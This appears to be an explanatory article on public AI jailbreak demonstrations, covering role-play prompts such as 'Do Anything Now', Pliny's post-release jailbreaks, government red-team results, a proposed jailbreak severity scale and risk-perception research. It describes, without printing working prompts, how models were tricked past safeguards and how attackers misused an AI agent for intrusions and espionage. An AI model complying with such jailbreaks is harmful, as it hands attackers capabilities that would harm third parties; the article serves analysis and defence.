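# How Public Jailbreak Demonstrations Shape Trust in AI and Pressure for Regulation

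## Public jailbreak demonstrations and the people who react to them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak demonstration is a public display of a jailbreak or similar trick that has worked, usually in a screenshot, video or social media post. People have produced these demonstrations steadily since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) explains that the word "jailbreak" alludes to the ways people got around restrictions on devices such as the iPhone to add their own apps.

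Most people who see a jailbreak demonstration lack the technical knowledge to judge it. They may be customers wondering whether to trust a chatbot, managers who have just put one on the company website, or officials under pressure to regulate. They still react, and their reactions may not match the danger.

### Why chatbots have safeguards, and why these fail

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to write plausible replies. That text covers poisons, hacking, fraud and racial abuse, so a model can often produce material that its developer does not want to give the public. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

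Developers now stack several safeguards. Anthropic protects its Claude Fable 5 model with safety training (the model learns to refuse), classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), access controls and offline monitoring. The International AI Safety Report (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this approach defence-in-depth. If one layer fails, the others limit the damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reprints the usual picture of this approach, a row of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but a harmful request gets through only where the holes line up.

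Models can be jailbroken partly because of how they learn. No developer can write a rule for every harmful request, so a model has to learn from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples help it tell the two apart, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, but no model generalises perfectly, so every model will answer some harmful requests.

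A developer that refuses every suspicious request also turns away many honest users, because someone who wants to repair a piece of software and someone who wants to break into it may use identical words to ask for help finding its flaws. Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. A developer that wants a more useful product narrows the margin and lets more requests through.

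Jailbreak defences have varied considerably in strength, even within 2026. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. The testers did find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all combining simple, publicly known techniques.

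Specialists expect someone to jailbreak any new model, so they learn little from the news that it has happened. They ask what the jailbreak lets people do and who can use it. A newspaper reader who assumed that the safeguards were solid finds the same news much more startling.

People also use the word "jailbreak" loosely. Some "jailbreaks" get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before a conversation starts. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes those instructions itself. In other cases, experts disagree about whether any safeguard failed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, read the White House's report on the alleged jailbreak that led to the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and concluded that the model was "working as intended". The programmer Simon Willison reported her conclusion on his blog and agreed with it.

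### Four kinds of demonstration

Press reports often label very different events "AI jailbroken". In each event, an AI system did something its owner did not want, but the events differ in who owned the system, who checked the result and how much was at stake.

Hobbyists who jailbreak a leading model are attacking the flagship product of a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which has strong reasons to defend it well. They choose the target, the forbidden request and when to publish, and they often include the working prompt, which anyone can then try, including people with worse intentions. Their claims can spread without anyone verifying them.

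A prank on a company's customer-service bot targets the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system made by itself or others in front of customers or staff. The result is typically something rude or absurd under the company's name. That reflects how the company set up its bot, but it is poor evidence of whether the underlying model would help someone attack a power station. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models. One said politeness matters commercially if a firm wants to use a model for customer support, but doubted that it had much "deep theoretical importance". Another thought a rude reply in a private chat was hardly worth worrying about, since only the person who provoked it would see it, and was more troubled by social media bots that pranksters could turn on third parties.

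Researchers and journalists also test models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, covers researchers who do "red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Their reasons included gaps in technical knowledge, their organisations' priorities and the wish to make models safer. Researchers may keep the dangerous details private. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Journalists usually run smaller tests. Metz's article, for example, contrasted ChatGPT's refusal to explain lockpicking with the cheerful instructions that a published jailbreak produced.

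Government tests are different again because the testers often work with the developer before release. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both do this, and the US Government Accountability Office has run its own test. The results may appear in a technical document that few members of the public read. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, the UK institute's testers built a jailbreak within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out on its own. This is stronger evidence than most screenshots on social media because a named institution produced it and the developer confirmed it, but it is much less eye-catching.

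### From role-play prompts to Pliny the Liberator

Researchers were attacking language models well before ChatGPT, but the work took technical skill. ChatGPT let anyone try in plain English, and anyone who read the reply could see whether the attempt had worked. People posted many screenshots on Twitter and Reddit. Inie and colleagues, who interviewed people attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, observed that public exposés appeared within hours whenever a major technology company released a new model. Their interviewees included professors, a game designer, a distinguished engineer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They had no agreed name for the activity. Some called it prompt engineering or hacking, and one called it spellcasting. One interviewee estimated that the active core was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who swapped ideas in group chats.

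The best-known jailbreaks of this period were role-play prompts. One, called "Do Anything Now", worked on almost any forbidden subject. By early 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, had opened a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors submitted prompts and voted on how well they worked. Albert also had a newsletter with several thousand followers, and told Metz that a successful prompt felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society saw jailbreaking as part of an old Silicon Valley habit, going back to the people who tricked the telephone network in the 1950s.

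An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models but would warn, suspend or ban users who persistently broke its rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering paying outsiders to find weak spots. The prompts quickly became less effective. One that could get the original ChatGPT model to explain lockpicking seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

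Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, has come to represent public jailbreaking. Pliny posts under a pseudonym on X and publishes a jailbreak soon after most major releases. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak at 2:29 that afternoon. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) gives explicit song lyrics and attempts at diagnosis from X-ray images as examples of its output. Neither is catastrophic, but according to the same article, Pliny's other jailbreaks produced drug recipes. Pliny claimed that no developer had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, while VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. Both may be right, since Pliny added that a few retries or changed words were usually enough to make a prompt work again.

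Pliny no longer works alone. A Discord community dates from 2023, and by December 2025, when Pliny appeared with a disguised voice on Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*, there was also BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to openness about AI security. In June 2026 Pliny announced a bypass of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that the dispute was about the difference between talking a model out of a refusal and defeating the separate classifier that guards the most dangerous subjects. A lay reader may not be able to tell from a screenshot which of the two has happened.

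Pliny told VentureBeat that the motives included an intense dislike of being forbidden things and the pleasure of personally beating well-funded research teams. Pliny also wanted people to see what current AI can really do, conclude that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors", and eventually favour removing them. Pliny has described public jailbreaking as a service to developers and has done some paid testing work. The posts are therefore partly advocacy, which does not make them false but gives Pliny a reason to choose the examples that make safeguards look weakest.

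Most of the people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were jailbreaking models out of curiosity or for fun, and many did it in their own time. Some wanted a job in the field, and others liked the attention, including one who had written a post that around 100,000 people saw. A number of them were worried, and at least one wanted to convince the public that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have the technology under control. These motives are self-reported. The researchers sought out people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime. Their findings therefore describe visible hobbyists and leave out anyone who quietly uses jailbreaks to do harm.

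Some demonstrators publish jailbreaks because the alternatives are poor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the reward programmes for reporting the most dangerous jailbreaks require indefinite secrecy, and that many jailbreakers would rather post on X.

### Three audiences, three outcomes

Consumers, including those who decide not to use chatbots, mostly want to know whether a chatbot will mislead them, leak their secrets or upset their children. Many demonstrations have little bearing on these concerns. Inie and colleagues give the example of a user who goads a model through twenty exchanges until it turns abusive. The result is unlikely to shock that user. But if the model reveals someone's private information after twenty exchanges, the risk is real, because nobody can predict when it will do so again.

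Deployers are responsible for what their systems do to other people. One interviewee described a website that wrote illustrated stories for children until an outsider got it to display beheadings, and concluded that some products should not be built while this weakness remains. Governments worry about people who will ignore terms of service. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A government's options range from asking for a patch to cutting off public access to a model.

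An audience shows proportionate caution when it changes its beliefs or behaviour to match what a demonstration shows about likely harm. Overreaction is a stronger response than the evidence supports, and complacency is a weaker one. This depends on what people could know at the time, so a precaution is not an overreaction merely because no disaster followed. It also depends on the audience. A universal jailbreak that yields expert help with cyberattacks gives a government good reason to act, but gives someone who uses the same chatbot for recipes almost no reason to stop. A shopping assistant that swears is a problem for the retailer to fix and does not need legislation.

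Between the demonstration and the response lie several steps, and a reaction can go wrong at any of them:

demonstration → evidence → perception → transmission → response

The demonstration is the public act, such as Pliny's post four hours after the launch of GPT-4o. The evidence is what that act gives a careful observer reason to believe. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no orderly record of their prompts or the replies, so a posted success seldom comes with a count of the failures and is often weaker evidence than it appears. Perception is the judgement an actual viewer forms, usually in seconds and without that count. Transmission is the retelling by other users, reporters, companies and officials, any of whom may omit that a jailbreak was narrow or that the developer disputes it. The response is what people do as a result. A customer may close an account, a firm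 may add a human reviewer, a ministry may draft a rule, or nobody may do anything.

A mistake at one step passes to the next, although a later step can correct it, as when a reporter asks an expert before publishing. Attention to one demonstration can also encourage others, which starts the chain again. One interviewee, who had gathered other people's jailbreaks into a widely read post, remembered only one complaint about it, that the publicity was turning jailbreaking into a new passion.

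## What a demonstration proves about the danger

Someone who sees a screenshot of a jailbroken chatbot may conclude that people can jailbreak the model, that its answers would help a person do harm, or that harm will follow. A genuine screenshot is strong evidence that people can jailbreak the model. It is much weaker evidence that the answers are useful, because most viewers cannot tell whether the instructions work or whether an ordinary web search would have found them. It is even weaker evidence that harm will follow, because someone with bad intentions would have to learn the technique before the developer blocks it, get past the remaining safeguards, and do the practical work that the chatbot only described.

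A viewer who treats proof of a jailbreak as proof that harm will follow is overreacting. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the viewer's belief should change. It combines what the viewer believed beforehand (the prior) with how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

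### How easily experts jailbreak models

A model is breakable if someone can jailbreak it. Suppose a demonstration appears with probability 0.9 when a model is breakable, because somebody nearly always tries and posts the result, and with probability 0.2 when it is not, because people post fakes or present permitted output as forbidden.

Now take a layperson who thought there was a 30% chance that a new model was breakable. Out of 100 such models, 30 would be breakable, and 27 of those would produce a demonstration. Of the 70 others, 14 would produce one too. That makes 41 demonstrations, of which 27 come from breakable models, so the layperson should now believe that the model is breakable with a probability of about 66%. An expert who started at 98% moves to about 99.5%. The general form of the sum is:

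odds after the evidence = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.2)

Both people multiply their odds by 4.5, which raises the layperson's belief by 36 percentage points and the expert's by 1.5. Neither has made a mistake, so public surprise at a jailbreak is not a sign of irrationality. If anything, the layperson is still too trusting, because they are less sure after the demonstration than the expert was before it.

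Test results support the expert's starting point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems released up to October 2025. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked, and the jailbroken models answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

The institute compared how long it took to break the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to break the older one with an attack that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and a new technique, and the institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute, attributed the improvement to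 effort and investment rather than to models becoming smarter. Data from a public attack competition are consistent with his explanation, since a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

Progress has also been uneven. Developers have defended biology much better than most other subjects, and the institute found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are the hardest to protect. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot patch a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

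The institute's 2026 results continue the pattern. According to The Decoder, its testers took six hours to build a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and did not seem to weaken the model's hacking skills. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

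Other testers found large differences between developers. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Models that withstood this test could still be vulnerable to other attacks. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had led GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

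Defences have improved again since then, at least by the developers' own measures. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate on a fixed set of tests does not show how long a determined expert would need, so it cannot be compared directly with the institute's hours. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a narrower outside check in December, in which every version of the model with full production safeguards refused to help with a task about evading biological screening. An early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the replacement refused every time.

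The effort a jailbreak took is more informative than the fact that it happened, but a screenshot rarely shows that effort. A product that can be jailbroken in ten minutes with a public prompt is very different from one that takes seven hours of expert work.

### A forbidden answer may not be a useful one

The capability gain from a jailbreak is how much more it lets someone do than they could with tools they already had. Suppose that 5% of jailbreaks bring a serious capability gain, and that people post screenshots of 90% of these and 60% of the rest, because hobbyists post trivial successes too. Of 1,000 jailbreaks, 50 would bring a serious gain. People would post screenshots of 45 of those and 570 of the other 950. Seeing a screenshot would therefore raise the probability of a serious gain from 5% to about 7%.

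An independent test of capability gain is much more informative. Specialists check whether the output is correct and whether people could have got it elsewhere. If the test came out positive for 80% of jailbreaks with a serious gain and 8% of the rest, it would flag 40 of the 50 serious jailbreaks and 76 of the 950 others. A positive result would then raise the probability that a jailbreak is serious to about 34%, which is still below half because serious cases are rare. A negative result would lower it to about 1%.

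If ten screenshots come from people trying the same prompt, they mostly confirm that the prompt works, which the first one had already shown. The other nine add no evidence about whether the answers are useful, so they can't replace a test of that. Anyone who treated the ten as independent pieces of evidence would wrongly multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and arrive at a probability of about 75%.

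The UK AI Security Institute gives a similar warning about its own results. It tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, but notes that compliance "may not be indicative of risk" because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The warning applies even more to a stranger's post, which has had no quality control.

The 5% prior is the most debatable number in the example, and it should rise as models improve. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the models could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had built securely, without deliberately leaving a way in. *Cyber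 Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that test, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with the cyber safeguards switched off. The test therefore doesn't measure how often those safeguards fail, but it does show what the models could do if a jailbreak got past all of them.

If the prior were 20% instead of 5%, the same screenshot would raise the probability of a serious gain to 27%, and the same positive test would raise it to 71%. A viewer who had learned to ignore jailbreaks after years of harmless ones would be relying on an outdated prior.

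How strongly to react also depends on the stakes and the burden of reacting. A 7% chance that a jailbreak gives real help with attacks on hospitals is ample reason for a government to commission an independent test, which is cheap, but a poor reason to withdraw a widely used model, which would burden every honest user. At 34%, restricting the most dangerous functions while experts finish their work begins to look reasonable.

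### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Until mid-2026 the industry had no common way to express any of this. In a paper of 26 June, written while Claude Fable 5 was still suspended, CNAS called on the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond in proportion. CNAS also wanted model developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to meet monthly to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

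Four days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return and proposed four criteria for grading a jailbreak. Anthropic was drafting the criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
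|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different harmful tasks the technique works on | It works on one narrow target | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much human effort turns the jailbreak into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
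| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

In a follow-up post, Anthropic turned the criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each criterion and adds up the results, unless the capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however famous or easy it is. The total sets the minimum level, which assessors may raise, for example when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a serious flaw in widely used software or when no fix is expected soon.

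The rules also cover output that looks impressive but is mostly wrong. If a jailbroken model produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the two, so the capability gain is smaller than it would appear from a screenshot of all twenty.

Anthropic based its proposal on cybersecurity's Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 by how easily attackers can exploit them and how much damage they can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will soon exploit a flaw. SSVC uses a decision tree to determine the response, such as patching now or waiting for the next routine update.

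The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what else is available at the time, whereas the severity of a software flaw is fairly stable. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in software that countless internet services used. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell in December 2021, assuming no other tool could, would have given attackers a valuable capability. A model that found it today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects it, even though the flaw still has a CVSS rating of 10.

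The baseline of "existing tools" includes other companies' AI models, so once one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaking a better-defended rival adds less capability and scores lower. The lower score accurately reflects what that jailbreak adds. But scores could keep falling while the overall danger rises, and an official who watched only the scores would miss the increase.

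The scale is also designed for cyberattacks, and its top capability score requires expert-level output or significant help to experts. In biology, help to beginners may matter more. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology experiment as non-experts with only the internet. A biological version of the scale would need to give more weight to helping beginners.

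Anthropic has an obvious interest in the criteria. It had just lost its main product for over two weeks, and might be expected to favour a test that it would have passed. It published the criteria in the same post in which it argued that weaker models could reproduce everything in the report that had led to Fable 5's suspension. Others dispute that claim. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak would get a low score for capability gain.

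The criteria are still sensible. Anyone judging a jailbreak's danger would have to ask what it adds, and the rule against lowering a score limits how far a developer can play down bad news. The more serious problem is who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the proposal, point out that developers currently grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and that a developer that boasts of withstanding attacks has a reason to understate the successful ones. Outsiders can use a shared scale to dispute a grade only if they can see the evidence behind it.

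The proposal has not got much further. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave urged other developers to join in and to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. In late November, Anthropic's page still called the scale an "early draft", and apparently no revised version existed. The draft also doesn't specify what a government should do at each level, whereas SSVC does this for software. Anthropic has promised to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but this promise binds only Anthropic.

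### Recorded harm and deliberate misuse

Even a high severity score describes only what an attacker could do. Records of what people have done come mainly from public databases of AI incidents and developers' own investigations.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive of more than 1,200 cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. Hoffmann sorted the causes into six groups and checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents. Three groups are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The others are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and working systems used in the wrong setting. A jailbreak can belong to two groups, since people often attack an AI system to misuse it.

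Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. Many of the cases involved simple, single-purpose systems. This is a useful corrective to the attention paid to jailbreaks of the newest chatbots, although the incidents predate the much more capable models of 2026.

Deliberate misuse is more prominent when researchers look only at generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents by hand. Most arose from how people used the system rather than from a technical fault, and malicious use was a prevalent cause. Most incidents harmed people who had never used the system. By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most of the harm fell on the person using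 it.

These findings do not show how often jailbreaks cause harm, because much malicious use needs no jailbreak. In 2023, members of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with a commercial voice generator, using it for roughly what it was built to do. Apps that create fake nude images exist for that purpose. Li and colleagues therefore recorded "malicious use" and "failure of safety guardrails" as separate causes, and one incident could have both. Anyone who cites how common malicious use is as evidence that jailbreaks are dangerous is counting many cases that better safeguards against jailbreaking would not have stopped.

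The databases also depend on what reporters choose to cover. Hoffmann warns that this probably makes spectacular misuse look more common than it is, relative to duller failures. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. Both choices exaggerate some dangers. But competent criminals who jailbreak models in private do not publicize it, so the cases that matter most to a government are the least likely to appear.

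Developers can see some of that hidden activity. In 2025 Anthropic described an attacker who gave an AI system a cover story, then had it break into company networks, steal data and write ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. Late that year Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used its Claude Code tool against roughly thirty organisations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that the model did most of the work by itself. By September 2026 Anthropic had found criminal groups and politically motivated hackers running similar campaigns.

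The espionage campaign differed from the usual jailbreak screenshot, in which a chatbot reveals a forbidden fact. When Anthropic scored misuse cases for risk, it gave this one the maximum of 100, although the attackers had used no more techniques than medium-risk groups did. They stood out because they had built software around the model that let it link the stages of an attack. For attackers with such software, a jailbreak that yields only mundane help at each stage could be more dangerous than one that yields a single shocking paragraph.

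Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write, and some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. These reports show that dangerous people want what jailbreaks offer. They are much less clear about how much the models added to what those people could already do, and nobody knows how many of them learned a technique from a public post.

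The count of known cases also depends on how thoroughly developers look for misuse. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. On Fable 5, these assessments catch 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive checker flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues report that they have uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed. Some of the growth in recorded misuse will come from better detection, and developers that search less thoroughly will have less to report.

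## Why a vivid exploit can seem more dangerous than it is

Most people who see a jailbreak screenshot judge the danger by how it makes them feel and what it reminds them of. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly for hazards like nuclear power and pesticides. Their findings help predict which demonstrations will frighten people and which will only make an AI system look foolish.

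### Dread and the unknown

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated the risks and others rated the benefits. All of them then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. They also rated each risk on nine scales, such as whether people take it voluntarily, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly.

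The nine scores overlapped a great deal. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying ones, reduced them to two, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that dread mattered most in laypeople's judgments of risk. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk. Experts paid more attention to expected deaths per year. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items and X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

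*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a repeat of the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of perceived risks had hardly changed, and two similar factors still explained 84% of the variation in the scores. Dread had become more important relative to the unknown.

But the 2013 study did not reproduce the result that matters most for regulation. In 1978, people wanted the largest safety improvements for the hazards they considered riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score but, on average, thought that level of risk roughly acceptable. Both studies were small, so the later one doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to assume that frightened people will want new rules.

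The theory also works better for averages than for individuals. Across the 30 hazards, average perceived risk and the average wish to reduce it had a correlation of 0.81. When Slovic and colleagues compared people rating the same hazard, the typical correlation was 0.43. The correlation between dread and perceived risk fell from 0.68 to 0.19. The scales are therefore better at predicting which demonstrations will alarm the public than who will be alarmed. Some of the differences between people may come from their general outlook. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American survey respondents by their views on AI, notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to feel the same about others.

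### Memory, feeling and probability

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of names and then judged whether it contained more men or more women. In each list, the names of one sex were more famous but slightly fewer. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly chose the sex whose names were more famous.

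Successful jailbreaks are easier to remember than a chatbot's routine refusals, which hardly anyone posts. A casual reader may therefore know a new model only through the one time it failed, and will probably overestimate how often such failures happen. If news coverage keeps supplying fresh examples, this process can reinforce itself, which researchers call an availability cascade.

Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that availability affected their own results. Their participants were much more inclined than those in 1978 to see private flying and handguns as risks that kill many people at once. Only weeks before the survey, an airliner had crashed in San Francisco and a gunman had killed several people in Florida. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

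In the affect heuristic, people rely on feeling rather than memory, using their general like or dislike of a technology to judge both its risks and its benefits. As a result, the more beneficial a technology seems, the less risky it seems, even though many useful things, such as surgery, are risky. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic traced this pattern to people's overall feelings, using ratings of the risks and benefits of many technologies. An experiment led by Melissa Finucane in 2000 provided stronger evidence that these feelings cause the pattern. Participants who learned only about a technology's benefits often revised their view of its risks too, and the reverse also happened.

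People's judgments of AI show the same pattern. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible AI developments. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and the link was weaker among experts (−0.30). In the experts' overall judgments of AI, perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk, compared with about twice as much for the public.

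If people rely on the affect heuristic, a jailbreak screenshot could make a chatbot seem less useful to them, even though it contains no information about how well the chatbot writes letters or explains tax forms. However, Brauner and colleagues measured attitudes at a single point in time, so their correlations cannot show that one bad impression would have this effect. The 1978 study and its repeat found no link between average ratings of risk and benefit. This contradicts the affect heuristic less than it seems to, because different people supplied the two ratings, so one person's feelings could not have influenced both.

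Probability neglect occurs when people react to how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee using imaginary scenarios, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. People would pay only about 43% more to avoid the shock when it was 99 times more likely.

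A chemical attack is much more like the shock than the lost $20. Someone picturing the attack may react about as strongly to a screenshot as to a positive result from an independent test, although the test is much better evidence that the jailbreak is serious.

### Placing two demonstrations on the scales

Nobody appears to have asked the public to rate particular jailbreak demonstrations on the 1978 scales, so the ratings in the table are estimates. They compare a prank that makes a retailer's customer-service bot swear with a jailbreak that gets a leading model to help with a weapon.

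| Scale | Weapons-related jailbreak | Swearing customer bot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people harmed at once | Potentially very many | Nobody, beyond some offence |
| Gut feeling | Dread | Amusement or irritation |
| Control | Victims have none | The customer can close the window |
| Voluntariness | Victims need never have used AI | The customer chose to use the bot, or had no easy alternative |
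| Timing of the harm | Later, if at all | Immediate |
| Newness | New | Fairly new |
| How well people understand the risk | Hardly at all | They see the harm but not the cause |

The weapons jailbreak is similar to nuclear reactors and genetic engineering, which Slovic and colleagues found to be high in both dread and unknown risk. The swearing bot is low in dread and moderate in unknown risk. It may be most similar to the microwave oven, which people in the early studies found mysterious but not terrifying.

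The weapons jailbreak should therefore alarm people whether or not they use chatbots. It should also have high signal value, meaning people will see it as a warning of worse to come. Their alarm should depend very little on whether the jailbreak was narrow or the instructions would work. Support for strict regulation should rise too, but this prediction is less certain because the link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it was so weak in 2013.

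The swearing bot should have almost no effect on support for regulation. If it does any damage, it will probably hurt the retailer and make people less willing to use its bot.

The scales also predict that people will underreact to some exploits. In the 2013 data, hazards with higher unknown scores seemed slightly less risky to people once dread was taken into account, so novelty alone may not worry people much. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks may appear on screen as a few lines of code that evoke no dread in a layperson. A narrow jailbreak that produces a useless bomb recipe is likely to get a stronger reaction.

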